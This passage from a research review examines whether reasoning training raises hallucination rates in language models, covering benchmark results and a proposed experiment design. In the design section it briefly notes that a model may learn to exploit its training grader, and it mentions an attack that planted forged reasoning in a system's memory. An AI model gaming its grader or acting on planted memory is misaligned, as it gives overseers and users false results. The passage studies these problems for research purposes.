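Among the open models in the launch results, larger ones generally answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size. Jackson and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on more than scale. This fits the training experiments, where a different reward changed how often a model abstained.

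Turning up the effort made little difference at the top of the range. Fable 5.2 scored as follows on version 1.1, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Effort | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |

The gains are small, and more thinking did not increase false answers, but these figures cover only the three highest settings. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the biggest changes came when a model began to think at all or went from low to high effort.

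Effort matters much more for the other work that Artificial Analysis tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the general index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. The index consists mostly of coding, science and office work, where reasoning can help a model make progress. Google's 4% rates came from Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, so a model can reason at length and still decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

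### Summaries of a supplied text

Reasoning models did worse on a test that requires no factual recall. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise articles using only the information in them. A Vectara program scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara calculates the hallucination rate from the articles a model agrees to summarise and reports refusals separately.

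The first evidence of a problem came in early 2025, when Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported a hallucination rate of 14.3% for R1. This was much higher than V3's rate, although the two models differ in more than reasoning training.

By late 2025, the leading models had become hard to tell apart on the original 1,000 articles, and Vectara replaced the articles with a set of more than 7,700. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex, such as an extract from an electronic device's technical manual. Hallucination rates rose for most models, as the company had intended. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 and R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

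With so many articles, chance can't explain a gap of ten points. The theory about guessing can't explain much of it either, because the model is given the article and seldom needs to abstain. The gap may arise because reasoning models draw inferences or add background knowledge, which Vectara's instructions forbid even when the additions are true.

Summary length could also contribute. Vectara grades each summary as a whole, so a detailed summary has more chances to fail than a brief one. Testing each model with thinking on and off, and counting errors per claim, would help separate these explanations.

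The list doesn't divide neatly into reasoning and conventional models either, because DeepSeek-V3.2, which was among the best, can run with thinking on or off. In training experiments by Nie and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning made a small model's final answers more faithful to a supplied passage, but not its chains of thought. Vectara's results are reasonable evidence that many strong reasoning models of 2025 were less faithful summarisers than some cheaper alternatives. They don't show a rise over time, because the harder articles raised the rates. Vectara says leading models had improved steadily on the original set.

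### Long answers that need citations

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations closer to professional use. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that, the night before the alleged crime, an accused mechanic talked of visiting a city about 1,000 miles away. After each of the first two replies, another language model generated a follow-up question. Every request included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

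An automated judge then took up to five claims from each reply and looked for the cited sources, reading web pages and PDFs in full when necessary. A claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source didn't exist, had the wrong details, or didn't support the claim, even if the claim was true. For programming, the judge marked a whole reply as a hallucination if it included a nonexistent package or function, or invented an argument for a real function.

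To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the opening questions in each of the three subjects that needed citations. They checked the judge against two people on about 120 claims. The judge agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether a source was correctly cited and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively.

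Average hallucination rates were high for every model:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | |

Thinking reduced hallucination in both OpenAI models but made almost no difference overall to DeepSeek's. On programming, it raised DeepSeek's hallucination rate from 67.8% to 74.6% and lowered GPT-5's from 50.3% to 41.2%. OpenAI's newer reasoning model also hallucinated less than its older one on this kind of test, with or without thinking.

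Larger models also did better. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. In Anthropic's family, it fell from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus 4.5. By contrast, Haiku had the lowest rate of any model on AA-Omniscience at launch because it declined short questions. Models are less likely to decline when asked for a detailed, referenced explanation, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often when asked short questions.

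They also varied the effort setting on the legal questions. The number of distinct references is a rough measure of how much detail a model supplied.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Distinct references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| | High | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
| | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
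| | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell sharply with thinking turned on, but showed no steady trend as effort increased further. Opus's rate hardly changed. But these are rates per claim, and Opus cited 46% more references at high effort than at low. If it also made more claims, a constant rate would mean more false or unsupported claims in each answer, which would matter to users who read the whole answer. *HalluHard*, the project's website, also warns that longer responses from stronger reasoning models can increase the risk of hallucination.

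Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn on the subjects that needed citations but tended to fall on programming, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

### What web search fixes

Models with web search have largely solved short factual quizzes. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and search, close to the limit for a test in which about 3% of the questions have errors. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on *HalluHard*, from 60.0% to 30.2%, but it still produced nearly one hallucination for every three claims or programming replies.

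The remaining errors are mostly of a different kind. These are the failure rates on research questions, where a single claim can fail in both ways:

| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| With web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| With web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented or garbled references, but did much less to make GPT-5.2 describe papers accurately. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. They suggest that Claude did better partly because it cited more encyclopaedias, whose pages it could read. Readers will find it harder to catch a real paper that doesn't support the claim than an invented one, because they have to read the paper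 instead of just searching for its title.

Search didn't always lower hallucination rates. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Fan and colleagues then asked 350 short questions that didn't require long answers, to see when models would abstain. Some were about obscure but real artworks and papers, and others were about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items. Unlike invented items, obscure ones have usually left some trace in the training data, so the model has a small chance of guessing right. This would also help explain why a model as knowledgeable as Fable still guesses on many of the questions it gets wrong.

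On these questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with thinking on than off, especially about obscure items. DeepSeek's models abstained less often with thinking on, the same trend that Kirichenko and colleagues had found in *AbstentionBench*. The effect of reasoning on abstention seems to vary by model.

### Invented tool calls

Models increasingly work as agents, where they can make errors that no quiz would detect, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or using an irrelevant one as though it could do the job. *The Reasoning Trap* found that such errors rose as a small model learned to solve tasks with tools, but the model might simply have learned to call tools all the time.

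A second experiment trained the model without tools, using only GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used. The model's accuracy at mathematics rose. Its rate of invented tool use also kept rising as training went on, both when it had no tool available and when it had only an irrelevant one. Training with tools therefore cannot be the only cause of the increase.

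It is also some of the clearest evidence that more reasoning training can increase hallucination, at least for a small model over a short run. *The Reasoning Trap* goes further and concludes that reinforcing chains of reasoning inherently biases models towards confident, unfounded output. The experiment doesn't establish that, because adding some unsolvable problems to the training might have reversed the effect, as it did for abstention in Song and colleagues' experiments.

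Commercial models, by contrast, have improved on at least one related test. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra almost always reported that its search tool wasn't working, while its predecessor usually didn't. Developers can apparently train models to do this once they test for it. Artificial Analysis now penalises a similar problem in legal work. Its version of a benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement.

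### Why the ranking changes with the test

OpenAI's o3, whose wrong answers about people prompted the original headlines, had the lowest average hallucination rate on the hardest part of *HalluWorld*, the test built on small simulated worlds. Liu and colleagues selected the 12 combinations of task and text format in which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more. o3 averaged 15.5% on these, compared with 17.1% for the much newer GPT-5.5 with thinking on.

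Thinking also helped the two Claude models on this subset. It lowered the average rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Sonnet 4.6, although it had slightly raised the rate for both across all the grid worlds. *HalluWorld* supplies all the relevant information and tests whether the model can keep track of it, which is the kind of task reasoning models do best. PersonQA instead tested o3 on facts it may never have learned.

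*HalluHard* shows that newer generations of models also do better on long answers, though from a much worse starting point, so hallucination has not simply moved from quizzes into longer work. But a user who judged models only by closed-book results would miss errors that remain common elsewhere, especially citations to real sources that don't support the claim.

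## What study could isolate the effect of reasoning

Most experiments that changed only the training used small models and short runs, while the leading commercial models being compared differ in many ways besides reasoning. A decisive study would have to hold everything except reasoning constant and continue the training long enough to show a trend.

### What researchers must hold fixed

At least eight things besides reasoning can change a hallucination rate:

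| Hold fixed | How a difference could mislead |
|---|---|
| Base model | One model may know more facts or abstain more often from the start. |
| Training problems | A few unanswerable problems can teach a model to abstain. |
| Supervised examples | Examples that always reach an answer can discourage abstention before reinforcement learning begins. |
| Reward | Guessing may pay under one reward and not another. |
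| Abstention instructions | A model told to answer only when sure may decline questions it would otherwise guess at. |
| Tools | Search can supply facts that the model never learned. |
| Question set | Harder questions raise the error rate even if the model is the same. |
| Grader | One grader may count a false denial as an abstention and another as a wrong answer. |

Abstention causes the most confusion, because a change in how often a model answers can look like a change in what it knows. In the earlier example, model B's knowledge stayed the same when it began guessing on the 50 questions it used to skip. But its accuracy rose from 30% to 45%, which looks like a gain in knowledge, and its error rate among attempts rose from 40% to 55%, which looks like a loss.

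The starting abstention rate can reverse the result of an experiment. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with a right-or-wrong reward. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model, before and after training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 37.0% | 32.5% → 0% | 44.5% → 63.0% | 66% → 63% |
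| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.7% → 56.3% | 6.0% → 0% | 55.3% → 43.7% | 59% → 44% |

Both models became more accurate and stopped abstaining. Before the training, Qwen had declined about a third of the questions, so it had many more abstentions than Llama to turn into guesses. False answers increased for Qwen and decreased for Llama, so a study of only one model would have missed that the effect differed between them. The training used factual questions, so the results don't show what training on mathematics would have done.

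### How the 2026 review separates the explanations

The October 2026 review by Yu and colleagues grades evidence partly by how researchers obtained it. An experiment that changes one factor can test that factor's effect, but comparing complete systems or sorting a model's existing chains of thought into groups cannot. The review also has separate categories for direct evidence from a single setting, support from several compatible studies, and sparse or conflicting evidence.

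It then separates five hypotheses about how reasoning might lead to errors:

| Hypothesis | Evidence so far | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked claims accumulate | Limited or mixed | Start from the same chain of thought, vary the checking and stopping rules, and count both new errors and corrections. |
| Rewards favour answering | Several compatible studies | Randomly assign different rewards to copies of one base model, and count wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions. |
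| Relevance outweighs evidence | Limited or mixed | Vary a claim's relevance and its support separately, using matched wording. |
| Models reuse earlier errors | Direct, from one setting | Plant true, unsupported and refuted premises, vary whether an independent check can repair them, and measure reuse. |
| Uncertainty changes what a model does | Several studies, with limited transfer to new settings | Change only the uncertainty signal, and see whether the model checks its answer or abstains. |

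The direct evidence for reuse comes from an attack that stored forged reasoning in a system's memory. The attack shows that reuse can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary conversations.

The hypothesis about rewards bears most directly on reasoning training. Those about accumulating and reusing errors matter more for the effect of thinking longer.

Yu and colleagues also propose a test for a trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability that an intervention causes and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability. The test looks for

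$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that would matter, which the researchers choose beforehand. The whole range of statistically plausible values must meet both conditions. If δ_F is 2 points and factual accuracy falls by 3, with a plausible range from 1 to 5, the study has not established the trade-off.

This test is stricter than the weakest claim about reasoning training, which is only that it increases hallucination. If training made a model hallucinate more without improving its reasoning, that claim would be true, but the model would fail the test. Failing the test also doesn't prove that training is harmless, because the study may have been too small to detect the harm.

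### Studies that already follow a training run

A few researchers have measured hallucination or related behaviour at several points during reinforcement learning. *The Reasoning Trap* found that invented tool use rose as training continued. As a control, it also compared training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without a chain of thought, using the same tool-use tasks and reward. When no tool was available, the original model invented one 34.8% of the time. The rate rose to 41.4% after training without a chain of thought and to 90.2% after training with one.

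The paper attributes this large difference mainly to the reasoning step. But the version with reasoning also learned the task better. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with a rise from 0.22 to 0.28 for the version without reasoning. Some of the extra hallucination could come from that version having learned more thoroughly to call tools. Comparing saved copies that had earned the same reward, as well as copies trained for the same number of steps, would help separate these explanations.

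A study that saved its first copy of the model at step 500 would miss early changes in how often the model abstains. Gao and colleagues plotted Llama's right, wrong and abstained replies to factual questions during early training. Under the right-or-wrong reward, abstention fell to zero almost at once, while accuracy rose steadily. In Song and colleagues' experiments with unanswerable mathematics problems, some models learned to abstain within the first 50 steps.

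The longest run with factual results comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers released a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps.

| Reinforcement-learning steps | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Factual questions (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7% | 37.0% |
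| 750 | 72.5% | 31.9% |
| 2,300 | 78.1% | 30.9% |

Factual accuracy fell by about 5 points in the first 750 steps and only 1 point in the next 1,550, while mathematics improved more in the second period. The report doesn't count abstentions, so the model may have given more wrong answers or declined more questions. If the drop in accuracy reflects more hallucination, most of the increase came early.

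Other studies tracked different outcomes during training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that a measure of overconfidence on mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during ordinary reinforcement learning. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a model for abstaining when appropriate. As training went on, the model abstained on more of the unanswerable questions and answered more of the answerable ones correctly. None of these studies counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on factual questions throughout a long training run on mathematics or code.

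### A decisive design

The missing study could work as follows:

1. Take base models of several sizes, such as 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, pre-trained on the same data. Fine-tune them all on the same supervised examples.
2. Train copies of each on the same problems in three ways: with a chain of thought and a right-or-wrong reward, with direct answers and the same reward, and with a chain of thought and a penalty for wrong answers. Repeat each run with different random seeds.
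3. Save frequent checkpoints, or copies of the model, early in training and then at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and more steps.
4. Test every checkpoint with thinking off and at several thinking budgets, using the same closed-book questions, abstention instructions and grader.
5. Count right, wrong and abstained replies, and plot the error rate among attempts against the share of questions answered.

Testing every checkpoint at several thinking budgets would separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking longer. Zhao and colleagues found that thinking longer could either raise or lower the share of wrong answers. The final test should use a different grader from the one used in training, because a model may have learned to exploit the training grader. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) used one language model to grade answers during training and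 another for the test.

To draw a full curve for each checkpoint, researchers also need to rank its answers by confidence. They could forbid abstention and measure confidence, as Yao and colleagues did, by the agreement among ten replies to each question. They would then calculate the error rate for the 20% of questions with the highest confidence, the top 40%, and so on. A separate point on the plot would show each checkpoint's ordinary behaviour, with abstention allowed.

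If training moves that point towards answering every question but doesn't change the curve, the model is guessing more with the same knowledge. If the curve rises, the model has become less accurate or worse at recognising which of its answers are wrong. Users get more false answers in both cases, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

In the version with a penalty, researchers should try several penalties, because a fixed one gives only one balance between accuracy and the share of questions answered, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. The order of training can also matter. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on a logic task with a generous reward for honesty and then reduced it, the model stayed at least 67% honest. When they used the smaller reward from the start, the model was at most 47% honest after 160 steps.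 A study should therefore apply its penalties from the first step and treat a penalty added later as a separate experiment.

### What would support or refute each claim

The main outcome should be the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, since this measures how many false answers users receive.

| Claim | Supporting result | Refuting result |
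|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training raises hallucination. | The share is higher after training than before. | The share falls, or the data rule out any rise large enough to matter. |
| More reasoning training raises it further. | The share keeps rising at later checkpoints. | The share levels off or falls after an early rise. |
| Hallucination will keep rising in future models. | The rise continues in the longest runs and largest models, and persists even with a penalty for wrong answers. | The rise disappears in larger models, or a penalty removes it without making the model refuse most questions. |

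The direct-answer version would show whether reasoning itself increases hallucination. If hallucination rose equally with and without a chain of thought, the likely cause would be the reward or the problems used in training. If it rose only in the version that reasons, that would point to reasoning, provided the difference remained when researchers compared checkpoints that had earned the same reward.

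Even this study couldn't fully settle whether scaling up reasoning models will increase hallucination. If a penalty removed the increase, developers would have a way to avoid it, but they could still use the ordinary reward. The result might also not hold for models much larger than those tested.

### How many questions the study needs

Suppose one checkpoint answers 50% of questions wrongly and another 53%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each checkpoint answers a separate random set of questions, the number needed per set is

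$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.50 and 0.53, the formula gives about 4,400 questions per set, roughly the size of the whole SimpleQA test.

Giving both checkpoints the same questions usually requires fewer questions than giving each a separate set. Only the questions that exactly one checkpoint gets wrong reveal a difference between them. If these make up 20% of the test, about 1,700 questions are enough. Roughly 200 would be missed only by the worse checkpoint and 150 only by the better one. If the checkpoints disagreed on half the questions, as two unrelated models with these error rates would, using the same questions would reduce the number needed by almost nothing.

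This saving applies most directly to the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The error rate among the questions it attempts is harder to compare, because two checkpoints may attempt different questions.

Small effects require far larger tests. In Liu and colleagues' simulated grid worlds, GPT-5.5 gave false answers 4.8% of the time with thinking off and 5.0% at low effort. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 180,000 questions per setting if each setting were tested on a separate set of questions.

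More questions also can't remove chance differences between training runs. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained the same model twice with different random seeds, and the results differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4.0 on a graduate-level science test. A 3-point change in a single run could therefore be due to chance. Olmo's factual accuracy fell by 1 point between 750 and 2,300 steps. That is more than the usual variation when the same model is tested again, but the fall might not recur in another training run.

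The design also produces many comparisons, because three model sizes, eight checkpoints and four thinking budgets give 96 combinations for each kind of training. If researchers tested 96 differences at the 5% level, they would expect about five to look significant even if none were real, so they should choose the main comparison before they see the results.

### What outsiders can run

Outside researchers could run a small version of this study on open models. Song and colleagues needed about 150 GPU-hours to train a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. Three kinds of training with three seeds each would take about 1,350 GPU-hours, or about $2,700 at the $2 per GPU-hour DeepSeek assumed. Testing would cost extra. Training for 200 steps could reveal an early jump in guessing but not a long trend.

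Researchers outside the labs can study longer training runs using published checkpoints. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's internal signals of reasoning mistakes stayed about equally informative throughout. The same approach with factual questions could show whether a model can still detect doubtful answers as it becomes more willing to give them.

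*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested Olmo 3 reasoning models from three training stages and repeated the tests with thinking suppressed. Researchers could use this method to measure factual errors, though the stages differ in data and training methods. To isolate the effect of the amount of training, they would have to compare checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run.

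Only developers can run the study on the largest commercial models, because they hold the base models, intermediate checkpoints, training problems, rewards and full chains of thought. A developer could provide much better evidence without releasing the models. It could give every checkpoint from one run the same closed-book test and publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, along with how the reward treats abstention.
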